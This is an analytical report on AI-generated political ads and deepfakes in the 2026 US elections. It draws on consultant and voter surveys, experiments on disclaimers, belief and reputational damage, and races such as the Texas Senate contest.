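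Another survey asked more directly how campaigns used AI. Four newsletter writers and consultants from both parties surveyed 68 campaign professionals, split about equally between the parties, according to *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* in Campaigns & Elections. Overall, 87 percent used AI at least several times a week. *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, published in Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of the organisers, reported that Republicans used AI more to generate content, while Democrats had far more internal rules about it. This partisan difference fits the gap in ads better than the figures on daily use do, but with about 34 people per party, only a very large difference would be meaningful.

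### What consultants considered ethical

Consultants in the two parties disagreed much more about whether AI was good for campaigns than about how often to use it. But they were closer on the ethics of particular uses than the ads suggest.

One hypothetical case in the AAPC survey resembles the Republican senatorial committee's deepfake of James Talarico, which came out while the survey was under way. In the hypothetical, a campaign uses AI to make realistic audio of a candidate reading a quotation that had appeared only in print. If the ad disclosed the use of AI, 48 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats considered it ethical. Without disclosure, the figures fell to 19 and 13 percent.

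Republicans were somewhat less likely to call such audio unethical, by 36 percent to 45 percent with disclosure and 68 percent to 81 percent without. But the case involves a real quotation, and consultants might have disagreed more or less about ads like the one in which Senator Jon Ossoff says something he never said.

An earlier question was about ads made entirely with AI. With disclosure, 68 percent of Republican consultants and 56 percent of Democratic ones thought such an ad would be ethical. Without disclosure, 20 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats did. FiftyPlusOne dates these findings to 2026, but the other numbers it gives match the 2025 survey, so these probably come from that survey too. Very few fully AI-made ads from Democrats have come to light, even though more than half of Democratic consultants apparently found them acceptable with disclosure.

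At least three quarters of the consultants in each party approved of using AI for small edits, such as adding an American flag to the background. Democrats' objections to deepfakes therefore give little reason to think that they also avoided the trivial uses of AI that trackers tend to miss.

Some of the written comments were blunter than what strategists told reporters. One Democrat who had judged the Pollies, the association's annual awards, was alarmed by entries with faked video of opposing candidates. Another Democrat wanted fines for deepfakes because otherwise the side most willing to make things up would have an unfair advantage. This Democrat evidently thought deepfakes could work, which few in the party said publicly. A Republican argued that an AI dramatisation was ethically no different from hiring actors.

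### What voters found unacceptable

The association's foundation also commissioned a poll of 1,568 likely voters and published it in October 2026. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the results, including how much a disclaimer changed people's minds.

| Use of AI by a campaign | Unacceptable | Unacceptable even if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
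| Video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said | 95% | 93% |
| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Writing fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

The first result may partly reflect voters' objection to lying, since an ad that attributed invented words to an opponent by other means, such as an impressionist, might have done nearly as badly. The second is more surprising because a campaign could use a cloned voice to read a script that its candidate had written and approved, yet four in five voters objected even if the campaign disclosed the cloning. Their objection may extend to harmless uses, such as the restored voice of Bobby Rush in Jesse Jackson Jr.'s ad, although Rush was a supporter rather than the candidate and the pollsters didn't ask about illness.

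Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the disapproval, since 61 percent of voters in the same poll said they used AI tools a few times a month, and a quarter said they used them daily. The association's Julie Sweet told Greenwood that even heavy users didn't want campaigns to deceive people with AI. Similarly, in a Gallup survey on business advertising, three quarters of adults accepted AI for brainstorming or early drafts, but people were less comfortable with AI replacing real people's images and voices.

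Because 95 percent of respondents called the fake video unacceptable, the parties can't have differed much on it. If Republicans made up at least a third of the sample, at least 85 percent of them must have called it unacceptable, and the same is true of Democrats. The parties could have differed more on the question about the candidate's own voice, where the total guarantees only a bare majority in each party.

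### Party differences among voters

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults in February 2026 about a ban on deepfakes in campaign ads, and 83 percent of Democrats and 85 percent of Republicans supported it (*Common Ground 2026*, 2026). In early summer, the programme asked nearly 20,000 people the same question in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. Support ranged from 71 to 93 percent among Democrats and from 76 to 90 percent among Republicans.

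These surveys brief people on a proposal before asking for a decision, and their samples came from opt-in online panels. The briefings and the sampling could both affect the level of support, but it's hard to see why either would hide a large difference between the parties. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) found that 85 percent of Americans, including more than eight in ten in each party, thought AI-made political content was likely to spread misleading information about the elections.

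Support for a ban depends a lot on what it would cover. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, found that only 38 percent wanted to ban all AI-generated images and audio in political ads, while 45 percent preferred mandatory disclosure and 11 percent wanted no regulation. This is compatible with the Maryland result because the Maryland question was about deepfakes and didn't offer disclosure as an alternative to a ban.

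Democrats were more negative than Republicans about AI in general. The gap varied between polls, including one in May by Siena University and *The New York Times* and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign ads should not use deepfakes | 83% | 85% | Program for Public Consultation |
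| Public deepfakes must carry a label | 88% | 89% | Program for Public Consultation |
| Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | Quinnipiac University |
| AI is mostly bad | 42% | 27% | Siena and the *Times*, in FiftyPlusOne |
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 41% | 36% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI will harm the accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
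| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The five-point difference on AI's effect on the country is within the margin of error, but the other differences on AI in general are probably too large to be due to chance. Democrats and Republicans were closer in their distrust of AI. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 28 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans said they could hardly ever trust information from AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Axios that distrust of AI was the one thing right and left seemed to agree on.

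Strategists' fear that Democratic voters would punish AI use more than Republican voters therefore has some basis for AI in general, but much less for deepfakes. That makes it a weak explanation for the ads, because the parties' known ads differed most in their use of deepfakes of opponents, on which their voters had the most similar views. A general dislike of AI would be a better reason for Democrats to avoid visible but harmless uses, such as a labelled ad with a cartoonish background.

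### Whether Republicans excuse their own side

Voters may object to deepfakes in principle and still forgive one from a politician they like. In October 2025, YouGov showed 1,091 adults three AI-generated videos that President Trump had posted. In one, he drops sewage on protesters from a fighter jet. YouGov's *Most Americans react negatively when shown three AI-generated videos* (2025) reports that 96 percent of Democrats disapproved of his posting it. Among Republicans, 43 percent disapproved and 42 percent approved, and the word they chose most often to describe the video was "funny".

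Republicans were slightly more favourable to the other two videos. They approved of one showing Barack Obama's arrest by 48 percent to 38, and of one about a Trump hotel in Gaza by 45 to 35. More than nine in ten Democrats disapproved of each.

These answers suggest that a Republican politician could post AI videos without upsetting most Republicans. They don't show that Republicans are more forgiving of AI videos than Democrats are, because all three videos came from Trump and Democrats had plenty of reasons besides AI to dislike them. A fair test would also include AI videos from a Democrat, such as Governor Gavin Newsom's post of Trump in handcuffs. If Democrats found that one funny and Republicans were appalled, it would suggest that people were reacting to which side made the video rather than to the use of AI.

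The videos were also absurd, and nobody could have mistaken the jet video for news footage. Many of the same Republicans might have disapproved of a realistic fake presented as real. About four in ten Republicans still disapproved of the jet video, though probably few of them stopped voting Republican because of it.

### Why disapproval doesn't show how people vote

Voters who call an ad unacceptable in a survey may still vote for its sponsor, because voting against the sponsor may mean giving up their preferred candidate and, with that candidate, their preferred position on taxes or abortion, or control of the Senate. A Texas Republican could have thought the deepfakes of Talarico were disgraceful and still voted for Ken Paxton.

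In a general election, Democratic voters had even less opportunity to punish candidates for using AI. A Democrat annoyed by a Democratic candidate's AI-generated ad could stay at home or vote for a Republican, whose side had probably used more AI. Disapproval might matter more in primaries, where voters can switch to another candidate in the same party, though the polls on deepfakes didn't ask about primaries.

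In Verasight's May survey of 1,000 adults, *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 44.7 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write things like websites, advertising materials and canvassing scripts. Another 44.3 percent said it would make no difference, and 11 percent said they would be more likely to support the candidate.

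The 44.7 percent figure probably overstates how many votes a campaign would lose if it were caught using a chatbot. It includes people who would never have voted for the candidate, and a loyal supporter can be "less likely" to back a candidate and still be almost certain to do so. People are also poor at predicting how one fact about a campaign will affect their vote months later. The question was about written materials, so the answers are weak evidence of how voters react to deepfakes.

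Voters also have to notice that a campaign used AI before they can punish it for doing so. In an October poll by Scripps News and Talker Research, 43 percent of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). That figure can include only people who later realised, or thought they realised, that they had been fooled. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 56 percent of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell a fake video from a real one. Only about a quarter of the ads on Wesleyan's October list had disclaimers, so many voters probably saw AI-generated ads without knowing it.

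Voters who recognise an ad as fake may blame the wrong people or nobody, particularly if an outside group paid for it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that the emotional impact could last even when voters knew an ad was synthetic. An attack ad can also help its sponsor without making anyone like them, even if the sponsor loses a few supporters, as long as the opponent loses more.

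*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans that measured dislike of AI campaigning separately from its effect on opinions of the party using it. A poll that asks only whether an ad is acceptable can't measure that effect.

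## Whether such ads persuade voters or backfire

Democratic strategists expected AI-generated ads to hurt the candidates who ran them. An ad can also make viewers believe something false or lower their opinion of the person it attacks. Researchers have measured all three effects in experiments, though often with fictional candidates or older technology. The election results are weaker evidence than they seem, even in Texas, where the main target of Republican deepfakes won.

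### Opinion of the party responsible

In June 2024, Jungherr and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a party loses support when it uses AI deceptively. Their experiment recruited 4,451 Americans online, about a third each Democrats, Republicans and independents. Within each group, some people read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, some read about such uses by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing.

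Partisans who read about their own party were more likely to say it had broken campaign norms. But opinions of the party hardly changed, either among these partisans or among independents. The result was the same whichever party the text was about. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter, ruled out any substantial change.

Another of their experiments, with 1,985 people, also found no change in party ratings. But 38 percent of participants who read about deceptive uses of AI wanted all development and use of powerful AI paused, compared with 29 percent of those who read nothing.

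These findings count against the Democratic fear, but participants read short descriptions and saw no ads, which the researchers say may understate the effect of repeatedly seeing emotional material. Participants also rated parties, and most Americans made up their minds about the parties long ago. A candidate who is new to voters could have more to lose.

Attitudes to AI have also changed since 2024. Among the experiment's participants who read nothing, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats wanted AI stopped. By 2026, Democrats were the more worried party in most polls. The samples and questions differ, but a Democratic candidate in 2026 could have faced a penalty for using AI that didn't exist in 2024. The experiment came too early to test Travis Ridout's idea that using AI would make Democrats look hypocritical.

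*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a more recent study, did find that campaign outreach through AI worsened people's opinion of the organisation behind it in both the United States and Britain (regression coefficients of 0.55 and 0.48). It also made them more inclined to avoid the organisation's future campaigns. AI outreach had no significant effect on their willingness to take part in the campaign they were hearing about.

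This is only indirect evidence about the gap, because outreach differs from television ads. If the penalty extends to fundraising emails and texts, it would also affect Democrats, who adopted AI fairly readily for those uses.

### Disclaimers and the candidate who runs the ad

The evidence for a backlash against individual candidates comes mainly from studies of disclaimers. In 2024, Scott Brennen's team at New York University showed people online ads for two fictional candidates in county commission races. The ads carried Michigan's AI label, Florida's AI label or no label. The team also varied whether the candidate seemed Republican, Democratic or neither. The sample was about a thousand people, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

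In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen said AI labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate running the ad. He called the effects "honestly pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label.

The drop occurred among people rating a candidate from their own party or one with no party. People rating a candidate from the other party started with opinions so low that they had little room to fall. Brennen didn't report that either party's candidates suffered more than the other's.

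The result for attack ads comes closest to what Democrats feared. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label, but adding one lowered their opinion of the attacker and not of the target. Brennen had not expected this. In a two-candidate race, it would mean that labelling an attack ad left its sponsor worse off.

Both candidates were fictional, so participants had almost nothing else to judge them by. Voters know much more about a sitting senator, so a label would probably matter less to them. But Brennen pointed out that ads rarely change whom people vote for but can affect turnout and fundraising among a candidate's own supporters. Those are the people whose opinions of the candidate fell, so even a small drop could matter.

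The foundation of the political consultants' trade association found something similar. Its researchers used the same script to make two versions of an ad for a mayoral candidate, a conventional one and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Each viewer saw one version, with or without a notice that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad, and recorded their reactions from moment to moment.

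Approval of an ad's message fell sharply when the ad carried an AI disclaimer, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers became more sceptical even when the ad contained no AI, so they were reacting to the disclaimer rather than the footage. People who knew more about technology were less likely to lose trust.

The article doesn't give the sample size or the size of the drop. The association also wants fewer ads to require labels, so it had an interest in this result. But the finding agrees with that of Brennen, who had no such interest.

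Both studies suggest that sponsors can avoid much of the penalty by making the label hard to see. In the foundation's study, labels in large type reduced trust, while many viewers missed those in small type. The faint label on the Republican senatorial committee's deepfake of James Talarico would have been easy to miss. Most of the ads on Wesleyan's October list had no label, so a penalty that depends on labels would have affected only a minority of them.

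Labels seem to hurt written material even less. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. An AI label made the article seem less accurate but had little other effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies and found that labels didn't make the messages less persuasive.

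The Democratic fear was partly justified, because a visible disclaimer can make a candidate's own supporters trust the candidate a little less. That finding fits the Democratic firm GMMB's advice to clients about obvious AI. However, neither Brennen nor Jungherr and colleagues reported that Democrats would be hurt more than Republicans.

### Whether viewers believe the false content

People often can't tell that a video is fake if nothing in it is surprising. In June 2026, researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented ballot measure, showed them either a real video or a deepfake arguing for or against it, and then asked again.

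Almost 60 percent of the people who saw a deepfake thought it was real, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). Only half of those who saw a real video recognised it as real. Democrats and Republicans were equally unreliable at judging the videos. The real and fake videos changed opinions by similar amounts, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, about 160 people saw each video, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

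The videos made ordinary arguments about an issue, so viewers had little reason to be suspicious. In that respect they were more like Mike Collins's deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff than Ken Paxton's Bible ad. But the study included no real politician or party label, so viewers might look more closely at a video of a politician they recognize.

False claims don't seem to be more convincing when they are made with AI than with other methods. In autumn 2020, researchers tested fake scandals on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people, using a mock Facebook feed that also contained real stories about candidates in that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some people saw a deepfake video, while others got the same kind of story as audio, text or a skit with an impersonator.

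WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that a deepfake was no more deceptive than fake news in other formats. People were more likely to doubt a scandal that made their own party look bad, whatever the evidence for it. Deepfakes have improved much since 2020, so the comparison may be out of date. But the Utah researchers also found no sign that a synthetic video persuaded people more than a real one.

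### What warnings do to belief

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, that tested whether a deepfake still influences viewers after a clear disclaimer tells them it is fake.

The first two experiments used American participants and a 60-second video of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. The third used British participants and a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. Before the video, some people read a warning that it was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only that deepfakes exist. The table shows how many thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

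| What participants saw | Official and bribe (second experiment) | Influencer and meat (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 63% | not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47% | 56% |
| Real video, no warning | 90% | 83% |
| Real video, falsely called a deepfake | 66% | 79% |
| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | 10% | not tested |

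The specific warning removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the official's average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with one. People who couldn't hear the confession gave an average rating of −0.29.

Some people didn't believe the warning, but that explains only part of the video's remaining influence. In each of the three experiments, about half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still used it to conclude the person was guilty. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes two more experiments, which used a fake video of a witness making an accusation. A specific warning again only partly reduced the video's effect on judgments of guilt.

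The results may exaggerate what would happen in an election. The official was fictional, and participants had almost no evidence about him besides the video, whereas voters in Texas could compare a deepfake of Talarico with months of news about him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they had been asked to judge. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

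False warnings that the real video of the official was a deepfake reduced the share of people who relied on it from 90 to 66 percent. A politician caught on camera could benefit from the same doubt. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he was more worried about people dismissing real footage as fake than about deepfakes fooling them.

### Opinion of the person attacked

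A deepfake can hurt its target even if viewers don't believe it. In 2021, Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, and published the results as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). American participants saw either a real speech by Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, or a deepfake in which she seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters.

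In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that viewers found a deepfake of Pelosi much less believable than the real speech but still thought less of her afterwards. Results were similar for a Dutch deepfake in which a moderate politician appeared to attack immigrants. A fact-check after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not repair the politician's reputation.

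The damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician, since those who already disliked Pelosi had little room to lower their opinion of her. Brennen found the same pattern for sponsors, whose ratings fell mainly among members of their own party. A labelled deepfake could therefore somewhat reduce Democrats' enthusiasm for the target and Republicans' enthusiasm for the sponsor without persuading anyone to switch sides.

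Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. That suggests the June video of Talarico singing did little by itself to affect votes in November. But campaigns repeat their ads, and Americans who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought less of her than those who saw it once. An ad aired heavily in the last week of October would have a better chance of influencing the vote.

Clark and Lewandowsky also asked in their first experiment whether the official was suitable for public office. People who had seen the deepfake with a warning rated him 1.3 points less suitable on the seven-point scale than people who hadn't heard the confession. The effect is large, but he had no reputation to protect him.

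Gaskell reports in *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* that deepfakes in the 2020 study lowered people's opinion of the target about as much as other fake news and conventional attack ads did.

It is also unclear whether the damage depends on the target's party. Hameleers's American video attacked a Democrat, and the fake scandals in the 2020 study were about Democratic primary candidates. The targets resemble those of the 2026 ads, but these experiments can't show whether a Republican would be hurt more or less than a Democrat.

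### The Texas Senate race

Talarico beat Paxton on 3 November and became the first Democrat to win a Senate seat in Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). CBS News also projected his win (*James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats*, 2026).

Radcliffe (2026) reported in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough* that Talarico had 60 percent of the vote. The article appeared at about 10 p.m. Texas time on election night, while officials were still counting, so that figure is partial.

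The result is at least consistent with a backlash. Republicans had targeted Talarico with more known deepfakes than they had any other candidate, and he had made them part of his own campaign. In September, Sarah Kreps of Cornell had suggested to Axios that Paxton was taking an unnecessary risk, and that he would probably do better to let Talarico's real quotations "speak for themselves" than to expose himself to the public's dislike of AI.

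But there were other good reasons for Paxton to lose. Radcliffe credited Talarico's appeal to churchgoers, younger voters, and moderate and college-educated Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton's scandals. Elections in Texas had also been getting closer for some time. Beto O'Rourke, the Democratic candidate for Senate in 2018, lost by 2.6 percentage points. Ardary (2026), in *What James Talarico’s political shockwave means for Texas*, described the win as part of a string of Democratic victories across the country, so some of the swing probably had nothing to do with either candidate.

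A backlash against the deepfakes could have been fairly large and still be impossible to identify. If the deepfakes had made one voter in a hundred switch from Paxton to Talarico, the margin would have changed by two points, a big effect for one kind of ad. But nobody could separate that effect from those of Paxton's scandals or a good year for Democrats.

The deepfake ads may have helped Paxton, but not enough for him to win. By early October, the Republican side was spending far more on ads in the race than the Democratic side. Its defeat shows that the campaign as a whole failed, but Paxton might have done worse without the deepfakes. Talarico's replies make their effect even harder to estimate. If voters disliked the deepfakes only after he complained about them, his complaints were partly responsible for that reaction.

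### Races that point the other way

Some targets of AI-generated ads lost their races. A deepfake showed Representative Thomas Massie on a date with two Democratic congresswomen. He warned that the ad could mislead and rattle older voters, according to *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans* (McLaughlin, 2026). He lost the Republican primary in Kentucky the day after the article appeared. Senator John Cornyn lost the Republican nomination in Texas to Paxton, who had shown Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett.

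These defeats are weak evidence that deepfakes work, just as Talarico's victory is weak evidence that they backfire. President Trump had endorsed Massie's opponent, which matters a great deal in a Republican primary. Massie's supporters and Cornyn had also used AI in their ads, so both sides used AI in each race, and a side that used it would have won whatever the outcome.

In Michigan, a Republican-aligned super PAC used AI to put the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a fake family photo and in a game with cards about 9/11 and "Death to America". Kight (2026), in *The brutal 2026 attack ads even rivals had to respect*, also reports that Representative Haley Stevens, a fellow Democrat, withdrew her support for El-Sayed after a dispute over an ad she called antisemitic. She endorsed his Republican opponent two days before the election. Her reversal could easily have affected the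 race more than the fake photo did.

The clearest backlash of the campaign seems to have been unrelated to AI. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, ran an ad featuring the estranged mother of his opponent, Amy Acton. Both parties condemned it, and he took it off the air. In one internal Republican poll, Acton's lead grew by six points after the ad ran. A change between two polls is weak evidence that the ad hurt him, especially when a party chooses which of its polls to share. But Republicans worried that the ad might also hurt Senator Jon Husted, whose allies had run the AI-generated birthday party ad about Sherrod Brown.

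Strategists' opinions offer a little evidence about effectiveness. When Kight asked strategists which attack ads they considered the most damaging, they named ads about a Kansas senator's lawsuits against patients with unpaid medical bills and about a former Nebraska governor's vote to pardon a convicted rapist. Both attacks were powerful because of something the candidate had really done. Kight discussed AI-generated ads separately, as a new problem for operatives. In March, by contrast, strategists and experts had said that AI-generated ads seemed to be effective, according to The Express Tribune (2026), but most of the ads on Wesleyan's list had not yet appeared.

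### Why the results can't settle the question

AI-generated ads were a small part of what voters saw. Kight put total spending on political ads at a record $11.6 billion, and the post-election total Deck reported for AI-generated ads is 1.6 percent of that. The share was probably higher in a few races, such as the one in Texas, but even there most voters would have seen many more conventional ads. They also had news coverage, debates and the candidates' records to consider.

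Comparing races with AI-generated ads to races without them would not show whether the ads persuade voters or backfire, because sponsors chose where to run them. Outside groups spend the most on endangered seats and attack opponents who have a real chance of winning. If the candidates they supported lost unusually often, AI would look harmful even if it had no effect.

A group in Oklahoma ran an AI-generated ad against the Democratic candidate for governor, but the state reliably votes Republican, so a Republican win there would not show that the ad worked.

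A field experiment could give a much better answer. A campaign could show an AI version of an ad in some randomly chosen television markets and a version with the same script and real photographs in others, then poll voters in both groups of markets about the two candidates. The difference in the poll results would show how much using AI helped or hurt the campaign. Outside groups had enough money to run such a test in 2026, but they would have had little reason to publish the results.
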